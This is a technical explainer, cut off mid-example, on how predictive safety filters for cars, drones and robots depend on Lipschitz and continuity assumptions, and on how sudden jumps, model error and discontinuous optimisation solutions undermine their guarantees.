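# Smoothness assumptions in predictive safety filters and what breaks them

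## What a predictive safety filter does and why smoothness matters

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it steers. The controller proposes an action, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. The filter lets the action through if it passes a safety check and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. Engineers have put such filters on cars, drones, walking robots and robot arms, often because the controller is a neural network with no safety guarantee of its own. A predictive safety filter uses a model to predict what the proposed action would lead to before the machine carries it out. The idea has also reached software, where a predictive guardrail forecasts the consequences of an agent's action before it runs.

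*The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), shows that a designer with an ideal filter can leave safety to the filter and build the controller for the task alone without losing anything, since the filter blocks only the actions that would have made harm unavoidable. Ideal filters are rarely computable, and the guarantees for the filters that people build depend on conditions. Most require that something (the world, the model's error or the filter's own output) change no faster than a known rate, so that danger approaches gradually and a filter that checks often enough has time to act.

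### The parts of a filter

The state is a list of numbers that is enough to predict what happens next. For a car on a straight road, it might include the car's position, its speed and the position of any obstacle ahead. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Designers derive it from physics or fit it to data. A latent world model is a dynamics model fitted to data that makes its predictions in a compressed internal representation, often of camera images. Because no model is exact, many designers add a disturbance, a bounded unknown that represents wind, worn motors and modelling error.

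A digital safety filter makes one decision per sampling period, and the machine keeps executing the last action until the next decision. Hsu and colleagues caution that a guarantee that holds at the decision times must also cover the time between them.

The safe set contains only the states from which some sequence of actions avoids harm forever. A drone flying towards a wall too fast to avoid it is already outside this set, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. Finding some set of this kind is easy, since a robot that stands still usually stays in one, but finding one large enough for the robot to be useful is hard.

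A safety margin measures how far the system is from violating a safety constraint, and is positive when the system is safe. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter that uses the stopping margin, the room a vehicle would have left if it started braking now.

Hsu and colleagues divide every safety filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule. The fallback policy is the controller that takes over when the filter rejects a proposed action; full braking is a common choice. In each cycle, a controller proposes an action, the monitor predicts whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after that action, and the intervention rule uses the result to pass or replace it. The machine then acts for one sampling period before the cycle repeats.

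If the fallback works from the starting state, and the filter passes only actions after which the fallback still works, then a safe way out exists at every later moment, whatever actions the controller proposes. The fallback may never run, but the filter keeps it available. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists practical preconditions for this: fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can perform, and a backup for when the filter's own optimisation fails.

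### Three ways to build one

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, sort the main families by how each represents the safe set.

Backup-plan filters, which are predictive safety filters in the narrow sense, search for a safe plan at every step instead of describing the safe set explicitly. The plan must begin with the proposed action, respect all constraints and end, after a fixed number of steps, in a small region where safety is easy to maintain, such as standing still. If such a plan exists, the filter allows the action. If not, it looks for the nearest action that has one. In the algorithm of *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), if the search fails, the machine follows the rest of the last plan that worked. Model predictive shielding, a related method, needs less computation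 because it simulates one fixed fallback instead of searching. The full method has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which can be slow for nonlinear dynamics and may not finish in time.

A control barrier function describes the safe set with a function h of the state that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as the state nears the edge, where h may not fall at all. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues compare this to braking in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*. Among the actions that respect the limit, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action, which is a small, quick computation for a large class of machines. There is no general method for finding h, least of all for machines with limited motors or brakes, and a function designed by hand often covers much less than the full safe set.

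Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set. For every state, it finds the smallest safety margin that would occur if the controller did its best and the disturbance did its worst. If that margin is negative, the controller cannot avoid harm in this worst case. The filter can then leave the controller alone until the state reaches the boundary of the safe set. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed such a set for a small vehicle on a race track. The set shrinks inward from the track's edges as speed rises, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn. Standard solvers use a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables.

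*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) simulates a case in which the families of safety filter behave differently. The vehicle starts 8 m from an obstacle, moving at 6 m/s. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², and its controller does nothing.

- A switching filter based on the exact safe set waits until 3.6 m remain and then brakes at full force.
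- Their barrier filter steps in earlier (their formula puts the point at 6.6 m) and brakes gently at first.
- Their backup-plan filter, with 30 steps of 0.05 s, behaves almost like the switching filter, although nobody had to compute the safe set for it. The short horizon does cap the speed at 7.5 m/s, since a faster vehicle could not stop within the plan.

### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

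A function is continuous if its output changes by as little as one likes once the change in its input is small enough. That is a weak promise, because it leaves open how small "small enough" has to be. The Lipschitz constant closes the gap. It is a number L such that moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y| for all x and y.

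If a car approaches a parked van at no more than 20 m/s, the distance between them, as a function of time, has a Lipschitz constant of 20 metres per second. This is small enough to work with, because the distance shrinks by at most 2 m in 0.1 s. When a robot's fingertip presses on a hard surface that pushes back with 100 newtons for every millimetre of travel, the force is still a continuous function of position, but its Lipschitz constant is 100,000 newtons per metre, so a positioning error too small to see changes the force a great deal. The height of the ground across a kerb has no Lipschitz constant, because it jumps from one value to another over zero distance.

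A function can also be continuous without having a Lipschitz constant, and this happens in ordinary braking problems. The highest speed from which a car can stop within a given distance grows with the square root of that distance, and the slope of the square root increases without bound as the distance approaches zero.

The constant lets a filter use the current margin to bound the margin at the next decision. If the margin can fall by at most L metres per second, a reading of m metres guarantees at least m minus L times the sampling period at the next decision. With L at 20 m/s and a period of 0.1 s, a reading of 5 m now guarantees at least 3 m next time. A larger L requires a larger reserve or faster sampling. If no L exists, the designer has to bound the change in some other way, for instance by the size of the largest possible jump. If the designer assumes an L that is too low, the filter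 will overestimate the guaranteed margin. Wang and colleagues, like most writers on the subject, assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous in the state.

Whether a change is sudden therefore depends on the filter's sampling period. A force that builds up smoothly over a millisecond is effectively instantaneous for a filter that runs ten times a second. Here, a jump is a change of finite size within one sampling period that is larger than the model's rate bound allows.

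### A car that has to stop

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) can brake at 8 m/s², with a delay of 0.1 s between the decision to brake and the braking itself. It covers 2 m during the delay and 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m while braking, so it needs 27 m to stop.

Suppose a stationary obstacle comes into view at 60 m. The stopping margin is 33 m, and at constant speed it falls by 2 m per sampling period of 0.1 s. The filter can leave the controller alone for sixteen periods. It must then act, with 28 m remaining, and the car stops with a metre to spare. Waiting one more period would leave 26 m, which is too short to stop. The filter can act in time because the margin falls continuously from 33 m towards zero at a known rate.

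If the obstacle instead appears at 20 m, the margin is already minus 7 m when the car can first detect it. Full braking sheds almost three quarters of the car's kinetic energy, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 10.6 m/s. A better filter could not prevent the collision, because the car needs 25 m to stop even with no delay. If the sensors had shown 60 m of clear road one period earlier, the margin has dropped by 40 m in a single period, while the rate bound allowed only 2 m.

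Any remedy has to come before the obstacle appears. A car that must be able to stop for anything that appears 20 m away can drive no faster than about 17 m/s. Hsu and colleagues generalize this reasoning by proving that a robot stays safe in surroundings it has never mapped if it takes only actions after which it can still stop inside space it has already seen to be free. Their proof assumes that the surroundings are static, so it covers a parked van around the corner but not a child who runs out from behind it.

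### Four things that can jump

"The obstacle appeared at 20 m" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters, because several different faults produce the same number.

The physical situation itself may have changed abruptly. For example, a crate may fall off a truck and land 20 m ahead. Or the road may change from dry asphalt to ice with an obstacle 60 m ahead, cutting the maximum braking deceleration from 8 to 2 m/s². The stopping distance then rises from 27 m to 102 m, so the vehicle can no longer stop before the obstacle. Control theorists describe such cases with hybrid systems, which evolve continuously within a mode (gripping, sliding) and switch or reset abruptly between modes.

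The measured distance can also jump when the true distance does not. Suppose a van had been standing in the lane all along and the true distance to it shrank by a steady 2 m per period, but glare or a bend in the road hid it until it was 20 m away. The filter's calculation is the same as for the crate. A better sensor would have saved the car from the van, but not from the crate, which was not in the lane until it fell. The measurement can also jump because a detector reports an object that does not exist, making the car brake hard unnecessarily. Much of the theory sets measurement jumps aside. For example, Hess and colleagues assume a perfectly measured state in their analysis, and they list temporary occlusion among the effects that weaken the guarantee in real systems.

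A model's prediction can jump even when neither the world nor the sensor readings do. For example, a learned model may forecast that a cyclist 60 m ahead, in plain view near the edge of the lane, will ride straight on. If the estimated position then shifts by a few centimetres, the forecast can flip to a turn across the car's path. A model can also be smoother than the system it represents. One fitted to dry roads still predicts a 27 m stop on ice. Backup-plan filters are vulnerable to both faults because the plan depends on the model's accuracy. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail, so they add a recovery procedure.

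Last, the filter's own output can jump, and this may not be an error. The switching filter in the braking example goes from no braking to full braking in a single decision because its rule requires it. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes such on-or-off intervention as the norm. It causes two problems. The first is that real brakes take time to build up pressure. In the 20 m/s car, each extra 0.1 s before they take effect adds 2 m to the stopping distance, which a proof that assumes instant braking leaves out. The second is chattering, in which the filter switches rapidly between intervening and not intervening. The fallback pulls the state back from the boundary, the controller pushes it out again, and the machine shakes. Wabersich and colleagues saw this when they ran a switching filter on a simulated pendulum, even though the pendulum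 stayed within its limits throughout. Barrier functions were meant to smooth the transition, and theirs did on the same pendulum, except when the controller's own command jumped. But a valid barrier function does not by itself make the filter's output continuous. Wang and colleagues point out that continuity usually requires additional conditions.

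## Where the safety proofs use smoothness

The step of a safety proof that needs smoothness is easiest to see in backup-plan filters, because one such filter has two versions and only one of them needs smoothness. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) first design a filter for a perfect model, then rebuild it for an imperfect one.

### A backup plan under a perfect model

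At every step, the filter searches for a plan of N actions u₀, u₁ and so on, which lead through predicted states x₀, x₁, …, x_N. Among the plans that meet the following conditions, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposed action:

- x₀ is the measured state, and each later state follows from the model: xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ).
- Every state and action in the plan stays within its limits.
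- The plan uses only states and actions for which the model is exact.
- x_N lies in the terminal safe set, a region where the designer already has a simple controller that keeps the machine safe forever.

The machine carries out u₀, and the filter plans again from the new state. If it cannot find an N-step plan, it looks for one of N − 1 steps. If it also fails to find an N-step plan from the next state, it looks for one of N − 2 steps, and so on. Eventually, either the filter finds an N-step plan or the machine reaches the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over.

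The shorter plan always exists. After the machine carries out u₀, it is exactly at x₁, because the model is perfect. The remaining actions take it from x₁ through states the filter has already checked and end in the terminal set, so they form a valid plan of N − 1 steps. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so a machine that starts with a valid plan always has one.

This argument doesn't need continuity because it never compares two nearby states. The model may include kerbs, collisions and gear changes, as long as each one occurs in the model exactly where it does in the real system.

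### What model error adds

Suppose the machine ends up 1 cm away from x₁. The rest of the old plan starts from x₁, so replaying its actions from the machine's actual position might break a limit or miss the terminal set. The proof therefore has to repair the old plan and show that the repaired plan still meets every condition. This requires three assumptions, all of which restrict how abruptly something can change.

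One assumption is that the system can be steered back towards the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger measure the gap between the actual state x and the planned state z with a function V(x, z) that grows like the square of the distance between them. They assume that some tracking controller can shrink V in one step to at most ρ times its value, with ρ below 1, and that the controller's correction to the planned action is at most proportional to the gap. The filter never runs this controller, but if the controller exists, a repaired plan also exists, and the optimiser can find that plan or a better one.

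Wabersich and Zeilinger don't require a Lipschitz constant for the model itself, but they assume that a small correction can bring two nearby paths closer together at the next step, which still excludes many jumps. For example, two states might be a millimetre apart, on opposite sides of a kerb. If the wheel drops 10 cm in one case and stays up in the other, no small correction can bring the paths closer by the next step.

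The function a(x) that describes the terminal set, with a(x) ≤ 1 inside the set, must also be Lipschitz continuous with some constant L. If a repaired plan ends a distance d from the old end point, the value of a at the end point then changes by at most L·d.

The last smoothness assumption concerns the confidence map, which assigns to every state and action the set of errors the model might make there. The filter plans only where this set is small. Since the repaired plan runs through slightly different states, the set must not grow abruptly over a short distance, so Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that the map is Lipschitz too. They add that many common models meet this condition. But a smooth map is useful only if its sets contain the real errors. At the edge of an icy patch, the error of a model fitted to dry asphalt jumps from small to large. To contain the errors on the ice, a smooth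 map must already assign large sets some way before the edge, because sets that stay small up to the edge will be too small just beyond it.

With these assumptions in place, the filter keeps room for repairs by tightening its limits. At step i of the plan, it may use only a fraction 1 − εᵢ of each limit, where

εᵢ = ε · (1 + √ρ + √ρ² + … + √ρⁱ⁻¹).

Theorem 4.6 is the main result. For every ε > 0, there is an error bound ê > 0 such that the machine respects all its limits at all times with probability at least p, provided the filter finds a plan at the start and plans only where the possible errors are at most ê. Here p is the probability that the confidence map contains every error during the run.

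The proof gives ê as the smallest of several bounds, and the one from the terminal set is proportional to ε/L. If V is the squared distance and ε = 0.02, the error can be at most 0.02 when L = 1 and at most 0.0002 when L = 100. If the terminal condition jumps at its edge, the filter can tolerate no error. Another bound depends on the constant of the confidence map in the same way.

A single error outside the confidence map voids the guarantee for that run. The proof shows that the machine is certain to stay safe if all errors stay inside the map, which happens with probability p. The theorem does not cover the remaining 1 − p, where at least one error is larger. The machine may well stay safe in such a run, because the tightened limits often leave more room than the proof requires. But the repaired plan may also break a limit, and then there may be no full-length or shorter plan to follow,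 a case the algorithm does not handle.

It also matters that p refers to the whole run. Suppose each error has a 99.9% chance of staying inside the map, independently of the others. A filter that decides twenty times a second makes 1,200 decisions in a minute, and the chance that all 1,200 errors stay inside is only about 30%.

### How much room the pendulum needs

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum, half a metre long, with a motor too weak to lift it upright in a single swing. A learning controller had to swing it from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) while keeping the angle between −60° and 185°. The filter planned 20 steps ahead, each 0.05 s long. Its terminal set contained the states in which the pendulum was within 30° of straight down and turning at no more than 30° per second.

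They chose ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02. For the last condition in the plan, this gives

ε₂₀ = 0.02 · (1 − 0.99¹⁰) / (1 − √0.99) ≈ 0.38.

A plan therefore has to end within about 18.6° of straight down instead of 30°, which removes about 38% of the terminal set. The upper limit on the angle also shrinks along the plan, from 185° now to about 118° at the nineteenth step. With the same values, a horizon of 58 steps, or just under three seconds, would leave no room.

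The pendulum reached the upright position after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion in total, without breaking a limit. The same learning method broke limits when run without the filter. This supports the method for smooth machines, since gravity and friction in the simulation vary smoothly with the state. The values 0.99 and 0.02 came from simulated trials, not from known Lipschitz constants. The theorem guarantees that suitable values exist, but the evidence for these two is that the sampled runs stayed within their limits.

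### A plain Lipschitz tube

A simpler approach does without the tracking controller. If the model has a Lipschitz constant L per step and makes a new error of at most w at each step, the gap d between prediction and reality obeys

dᵢ₊₁ ≤ L · dᵢ + w.

The possible true states then form a tube around the plan, and the filter has to keep the whole tube within the limits. With L = 1.2 and w = 0.01, the tube grows to 0.01 · (1.2²⁰ − 1) / 0.2 ≈ 1.87 after 20 steps, so it no longer fits if the limits allow a deviation of 1. Its size is very sensitive to L, and at L = 1.5 it would reach about 66. With the pendulum's decay rate, the same errors add up to only about 0.19, because the tracking controller shrinks old errors as new ones arrive.

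*A Robust, Efficient Predictive Safety Filter* (2023) builds on such a tube, so its safety margins grow with the horizon, and a long enough horizon can leave no safe region to plan in. In return, the designer gets an explicit margin from known constants and a guarantee against disturbances that never die away. The filter needs smoothness only in the state. The model and the limits may jump in time, which suits buildings, where temperature limits might change at a fixed hour. These jumps do no harm because the model includes them in advance, just as a perfect model may include a kerb.

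### The barrier condition

For a machine with dynamics ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u and a control barrier function h, the limit on how fast the action u may let h fall takes the form

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the limit on how fast h can fall tightens towards the edge. For example, if α(h) equals h per second, h can lose at most 63% of its value in a second and never reaches zero.

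*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Bahati, Ong and Ames, 2023) relates the condition to Nagumo's theorem, which states that a trajectory stays inside a set if the velocity at the set's edge never points outwards. The theorem requires that each starting point have only one trajectory, and a Lipschitz constant is the usual way to guarantee this.

The argument can fail without a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the state is a single number x that is safe when x ≥ 0 and moves with velocity −2√|x|. The velocity is zero at the edge, and the barrier condition holds throughout the safe set with h = x and α(h) = 2√h. One trajectory from x = 0 stays there forever, but x = −t² satisfies the same equation, starts at the same point and leaves the safe set immediately. This is possible because the square root has no Lipschitz constant near zero.

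The velocity depends on the controller as well as the machine, so both need to be Lipschitz, at least near each state. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) therefore states the result for locally Lipschitz dynamics and a Lipschitz controller. The result does not cover a filter that switches abruptly between actions.

The barrier function h must be differentiable because the condition contains its gradient. A proof can relax this requirement to allow kinks, such as the one in the distance to the nearer of two obstacles. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) uses a barrier function with kinks and relies on a result that the condition need hold only at almost every moment. However, a bound on the rate of change limits the total change only if h has no jumps, because a jump is instantaneous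 and the rate of change does not include it.

### Margins for sampled control

Breeden and colleagues note that a digital filter checks the barrier condition only when it samples, which does not by itself guarantee safety between samples. A margin in h can provide that guarantee. If h can fall by at most M per second and the sampling period is T, a value of at least MT at one sample keeps h from falling below zero before the next.

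Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, calculate M as the product of a bound on how steeply h can change with the state and a bound on how fast the state can move. Their filter predicts h at the next sample and accepts an action only if the predicted value is at least MT.

Breeden and colleagues instead add the margin to the barrier condition. An earlier method used a margin that grows exponentially with the sampling period. They derive one that grows in proportion to the period, and another, based on the second derivative of h, that is at most half as large as the proportional one. An oversized margin can make the task impossible. In simulations of a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft reorienting, the new margins let the machine finish in cases where the earlier method failed. All these margins need numerical bounds,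 such as Lipschitz constants, that somebody has to supply.

Engineers often skip the calculation and simply sample fast, on the view that any violation will then be tiny. Bahati and colleagues worked out what this view takes for granted:

- The dynamics and the controller are Lipschitz.
- The effect of the action on h is bounded.
- That effect is itself Lipschitz in the state.
- A slightly negative h means that the state is only slightly outside the safe set.
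- The state moves at a bounded speed.

The proof uses the controller's Lipschitz constant because the machine applies an action computed for a slightly older state. If the state has since moved by e, that action differs from the one the controller would now choose by at most that constant times e. In a cruise control simulation, a car that started on the edge of the safe set left it at every sampling frequency shown. Adding a margin to the controller kept the car inside the set, even with slow sampling.

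Singletary and colleagues instead check the condition for every state the machine could reach within one period. To keep the computation manageable, they need the machine to be incrementally stable, which means that two copies of it under the same actions do not drift apart. A Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over without control, does not have this property, so they first add a feedback controller that makes it incrementally stable. Like the tracking assumption in Wabersich and Zeilinger's proof, this property requires nearby states to stay near each other.

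Now let h drop by up to J in an instant, at most once per period. The bound becomes

h ≥ (value at the last sample) − MT − J,

so the filter needs a margin of at least MT + J. Faster sampling shrinks MT and leaves J as it was. The obstacle that appeared 20 m ahead of the car cut the stopping margin by 40 m. The following reserve would have covered that jump:

| Decisions per second | MT | J | Margin needed |
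|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 m | 40 m | 42 m |
| 100 | 0.2 m | 40 m | 40.2 m |
| 1,000 | 0.02 m | 40 m | 40.02 m |

The change from dry asphalt to ice is worse. J is 75 m, because the same car needs that much more room to stop. The first jump uses up the reserve, so if a second can follow before the car has slowed enough to rebuild its margin, the designer must reserve room for both. The designer therefore needs to know how soon one jump can follow another, as well as how large the jumps can be.

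### What Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assumes

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability considers the worst disturbance, but that disturbance acts through the dynamics, which must meet certain conditions. *Contract2Reach* (2026), which develops a way to apply the method to machines with many state variables, assumes that the dynamics are continuous, bounded and Lipschitz in the state, and that the safety margin is bounded and Lipschitz. Bounded dynamics limit how fast the state can change, so no disturbance can move a crate into the lane instantly.

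*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) makes somewhat weaker assumptions. The speed may grow in proportion to the size of the state, and the Lipschitz constant may differ between bounded regions. The dynamics may also jump in time, provided the jumps are part of the model. These conditions guarantee that each combination of starting state, control signal and disturbance signal produces exactly one trajectory, so "the smallest margin along the trajectory" has a definite value.

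The Lipschitz constants also keep that value from jumping between neighbouring states. Two trajectories that start a distance d apart, under the same control and disturbance, are at most d·e^(Lt) apart after t seconds. If L is 1 per second, a gap of 1 cm can grow to about 20 cm in three seconds. This bound also limits how much the worst margins of the two states can differ. If the dynamics jump at a kerb, the worst margin can jump there too, and a solver that interpolates between grid points may misplace the boundary of the safe set. The proof requires a Lipschitz constant to exist, but the designer does not have to know its value.

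Moving limits also need a bound on their speed. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) lets a constraint set change over time but assumes its edge moves no faster than a fixed rate. This assumption holds for a van driving along the road but not for an obstacle that suddenly appears.

*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) identifies two assumptions besides smoothness that researchers often overlook, although determining the safe set from the computed values generally requires them. One of them holds automatically if the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly and its possible values form a convex set. Reachability methods for hybrid systems treat jumps explicitly, but they need a model of when the jumps happen and where they lead.

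### Recovery after a violation

A filter can be built to return an action even when a bound fails. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger added a recovery procedure that does this by replacing the hard limits in the plan with soft ones. The plan may exceed a limit at step i by an amount ξᵢ, called slack. The filter first finds the plan with the least total slack, giving extra weight to slack at the end of the plan. Such a plan exists from any state. The filter then chooses the action closest to the controller's proposal that needs no more slack than this minimum.

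The least total slack, h_PB, is zero when a plan without violations exists and positive otherwise. (The sign is opposite to that of h above.) To recover, the machine has to reduce h_PB. Softening the limits alone does not ensure this, because after one step the rest of the old plan may need as much slack as before. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits a little more at each step of the plan. When the machine advances one step, each remaining state in the old plan moves one place forward, to a slightly looser limit, and its slack shrinks. A barrier function for the last state makes the slack shrink at the end of the plan too.

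Their Theorem III.6 shows that h_PB is itself a barrier function if the dynamics and the limits are continuous, the relevant sets are closed and bounded, and the weight on the last slack is large enough. The proof uses no Lipschitz constant, because a continuous function on such a set already has a uniform bound on how much a small change in its input can change its output. This is the weakest smoothness requirement among the filters here that allow for deviations from the model. In simulation, a car travelling at about 5 m/s started outside its limits on lane position and heading. It returned to the safe set in every run shown, including runs from the extreme corners of the region that the theorem covers.

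The guarantee holds only from within that region, so a large enough jump can still put the machine beyond recovery. The slack also shrinks to zero only if no further disturbances occur, and *A Robust, Efficient Predictive Safety Filter* objects that persistent disturbances are common in practice. Recovery is also more useful for some constraints than for others. A car that crosses a lane marking can return to its lane with no harm done, but steering back to safety helps little after the car has hit a crate.

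### Certificates that include random jumps

The other approach includes jumps in the model but no longer guarantees safety with certainty. In *Synthesis of Partially Observed Jump-Diffusion Systems via Control Barrier Functions*, Jahanshahi, Jagtap and Zamani (2021) study systems whose state drifts, is disturbed by random noise, and jumps at random times. The jumps follow a Poisson process, so they arrive independently at a known average rate λ, and each moves the state by a known amount r(x).

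Their barrier function B measures danger. It is never negative, is at most γ at the start and is at least 1 in the unsafe region. The controller must keep the average growth of B below a constant c per unit of time. Drift and noise contribute to this average through the derivatives of B, as usual, but the jumps contribute the term

λ · [B(x + r(x)) − B(x)],

which compares B before and after a whole jump. It makes no assumption that the jump is small. The probability of reaching the unsafe region within a time T is then at most γ + cT. The idea behind the bound is that a quantity which is never negative and averages 0.1 can be as large as 1 at most one time in ten.

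Jahanshahi and colleagues applied this to a jet engine model in which one of the two state variables jumps by 0.9, on average five times per unit of time. They guarantee that the engine avoids the unsafe regions over 10 units of time with probability at least 0.89, even though about 50 jumps are expected. The proof still requires the drift, the noise and the size of the jump to be Lipschitz in the state, so that the random trajectory is well defined. The guarantee also depends on the assumptions about the jumps. If jumps come twice as often as assumed, the jump term doubles, and the limit c may no longer hold.

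*Safety Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and Frazzoli, 2022) adds resets that happen at intervals within a known range, again with Lipschitz terms throughout. Three versions of its one-dimensional example stay safe for 10 seconds with probability at least 0.94, 0.91 and 0.89. These bounds are cautious by design, and simulated runs did better. The bounds weaken quickly over longer periods. With the constants of the best version, the same formula gives a lower bound of about 0.82 for one minute and 0.19 for ten minutes.

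Such a certificate suits jumps that engineers can count, such as faults in a large fleet of identical machines. It is harder to apply to a child running into the road, because the rate of such events depends on the street and the time of day, and engineers cannot derive it from the machine's dynamics.

### The assumptions side by side

In the table, "the constant" means a numerical bound on a rate of change or on the size of a jump.

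| Method | What must be smooth | Must the designer know the constant? | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup plan, perfect model | Nothing | No | Nothing, as long as the model is exact |
| Backup plan with model error | The terminal condition and the confidence map; a tracking controller must shrink deviations | Yes, to calculate the tolerated error; in the pendulum test, simulation took its place | The old plan may be beyond repair, and the filter may find no new one |
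| Plain Lipschitz tube | The model and the limits, in the state but not in time | Yes | The true state can leave the tube |
| Barrier condition, continuous time | The dynamics, the barrier function and the controller | No | Several trajectories may start from one state, and one of them may leave the safe set |
| Barrier function, sampled control | The barrier function and the motion between samples | Yes, including the size of any jump | The margin can fall below zero between samples |
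| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | The dynamics and the safety margin, in the state | No | The worst margin may jump or have no definite value, so the computed safe set may be wrong |
| Soft-constrained recovery | The dynamics and the limits, which need only be continuous | No | The filter still returns an action, but recovery is no longer certain |
| Certificate with random jumps | The motion between jumps, and the jump size as a function of the state | Yes, the rate and size of the jumps | The stated probability may be too high |

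## How smooth models can produce discontinuous filters

The barrier proof needs a Lipschitz controller, but a safety filter defines its controller only implicitly, as the solution to an optimisation problem. At each state x, the filter chooses u*(x), the action closest to the proposed action k(x) among those that meet the barrier condition. When the dynamics, h and k are all smooth, u* is often smooth too, but Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers*, collect cases in which it has no Lipschitz constant, jumps, or grows without limit.

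### Robinson's counterexample

In 1982 the mathematician Stephen Robinson published a small problem with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and an action with four components. The task is to minimise ½(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + u₄²) subject to four constraints:

- u₃ − u₂ ≥ 1
- u₃ + u₂ ≥ 1
- u₃ − u₁ ≥ 1
- u₃ + u₁ + x₁u₄ ≥ 1 + x₂

The objective has a single lowest point, and the constraints vary smoothly with the state. At every state, some action, such as (0, 0, 2 + |x₂|, 0), meets all the constraints with room to spare, which is Slater's condition. Mestres and colleagues note that most optimisation-based controllers, including barrier filters, come from problems with these properties.

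As long as x₂ is at most zero, the best action is (0, 0, 1, 0). When x₂ rises above zero, this action no longer satisfies the fourth constraint. Raising u₄ barely increases the objective at first, because u₄ starts at zero, but its effect on the constraint is scaled by x₁. Raising u₁ and u₃ together has full effect on the constraint but increases the objective faster from the start, because u₃ is already 1. For positive x₁, the best action therefore raises only u₄, with u₄ = x₂/x₁, until u₄ reaches x₁/2. Beyond that point, u₁ and u₃ rise as well.

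Near the origin x₁ is small, so u₄ rises steeply. Between the states (s, 0) and (s, s²/2), it rises from 0 to s/2, an average slope of 1/s. This slope is 100 at s = 0.01 and 1,000 at s = 0.001, and it grows without bound as s approaches 0, so u₄ has no Lipschitz constant on any neighbourhood of the origin.

Mestres and colleagues show that under Robinson's conditions the solution is still continuous. It also has a weaker Lipschitz bound, which compares one fixed state with its neighbours but not the neighbours with each other. This bound can fail if the constraints vary continuously but not differentiably with the state. Continuity is enough for the machine to have at least one trajectory from each state. The weaker bound makes that trajectory unique in special cases, such as when the machine has a single state variable or starts at an equilibrium.

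When trajectories are not unique, a system can become unsafe. Suppose x₁ grows at ½ per second, x₂ grows at the rate u₄, and the safe states are those with x₂ ≤ 0. On the edge u₄ is zero, so the velocity never points outwards, and one trajectory from the origin follows the edge forever. But x₁ = t/2, x₂ = t²/8 solves the same equations and leaves the safe set immediately. The earlier example of such an escape had a square root in its dynamics, whereas this one comes from a quadratic objective and linear constraints.

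A discontinuity requires several constraints to bind at once. If a single barrier constraint binds and the action can influence h, the filter is Lipschitz near that state. The filter is also continuous for a machine with only one action, such as a brake, however many barrier constraints it has, provided Slater's condition holds. Neither guarantee covers a drone that must avoid several obstacles within its motor limits.

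### Jumps and unbounded actions

Without Slater's condition, the filter's output can jump. In an example from Mestres and colleagues, the controller in effect always proposes u = 2, and the constraint is xu ≤ 0. When x is negative, the filter passes the proposal. When x is positive, only zero and negative actions are allowed, so the output is 0. At x = 0 the constraint becomes 0 ≤ 0, which no action satisfies strictly, so Slater's condition fails there even though every action is allowed.

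Such points occur where the effect of an action changes sign. When a car is heading toward a pillar, steering left increases the clearance if the car is left of the pillar's centre line and reduces it if the car is to the right.

Another of their examples has the constraint a(x) + 2x₂³u ≤ 0. At the state (1, ε), for small positive ε, a(x) is about 2ε, but the action u is multiplied by only 2ε³. The filter then needs an action of about −1/ε², which is −100 at ε = 0.1 and −10,000 at ε = 0.01. As ε shrinks, the required action exceeds any motor's limits. If the designer adds those limits to the problem, the problem has no solution at these states.

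A simple linear program can test whether Slater's condition holds at a given state before the filter solves its own optimization problem. A designer can use this test to find the regions where the filter's output may jump and keep the machine out of them.

### A predictive controller with no tolerance for error

Backup-plan filters are a form of model predictive control, which replans at every step. The usual proof that a predictive controller reaches its target relies on the value function, the cost of the best plan from each state, falling at every step. If the value function is continuous, a small disturbance can undo only a little of each fall.

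*Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) describes control systems that are stable without disturbances but that arbitrarily small disturbances can destabilise. The same group's earlier conference paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), traces the problem to limits on the state and to short plans that must end at a prescribed point.

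A system with two state variables shows how a short plan can do this. An action u between 0 and 1 takes the state (x₁, x₂) to

(x₁(1 − u), |x|u),

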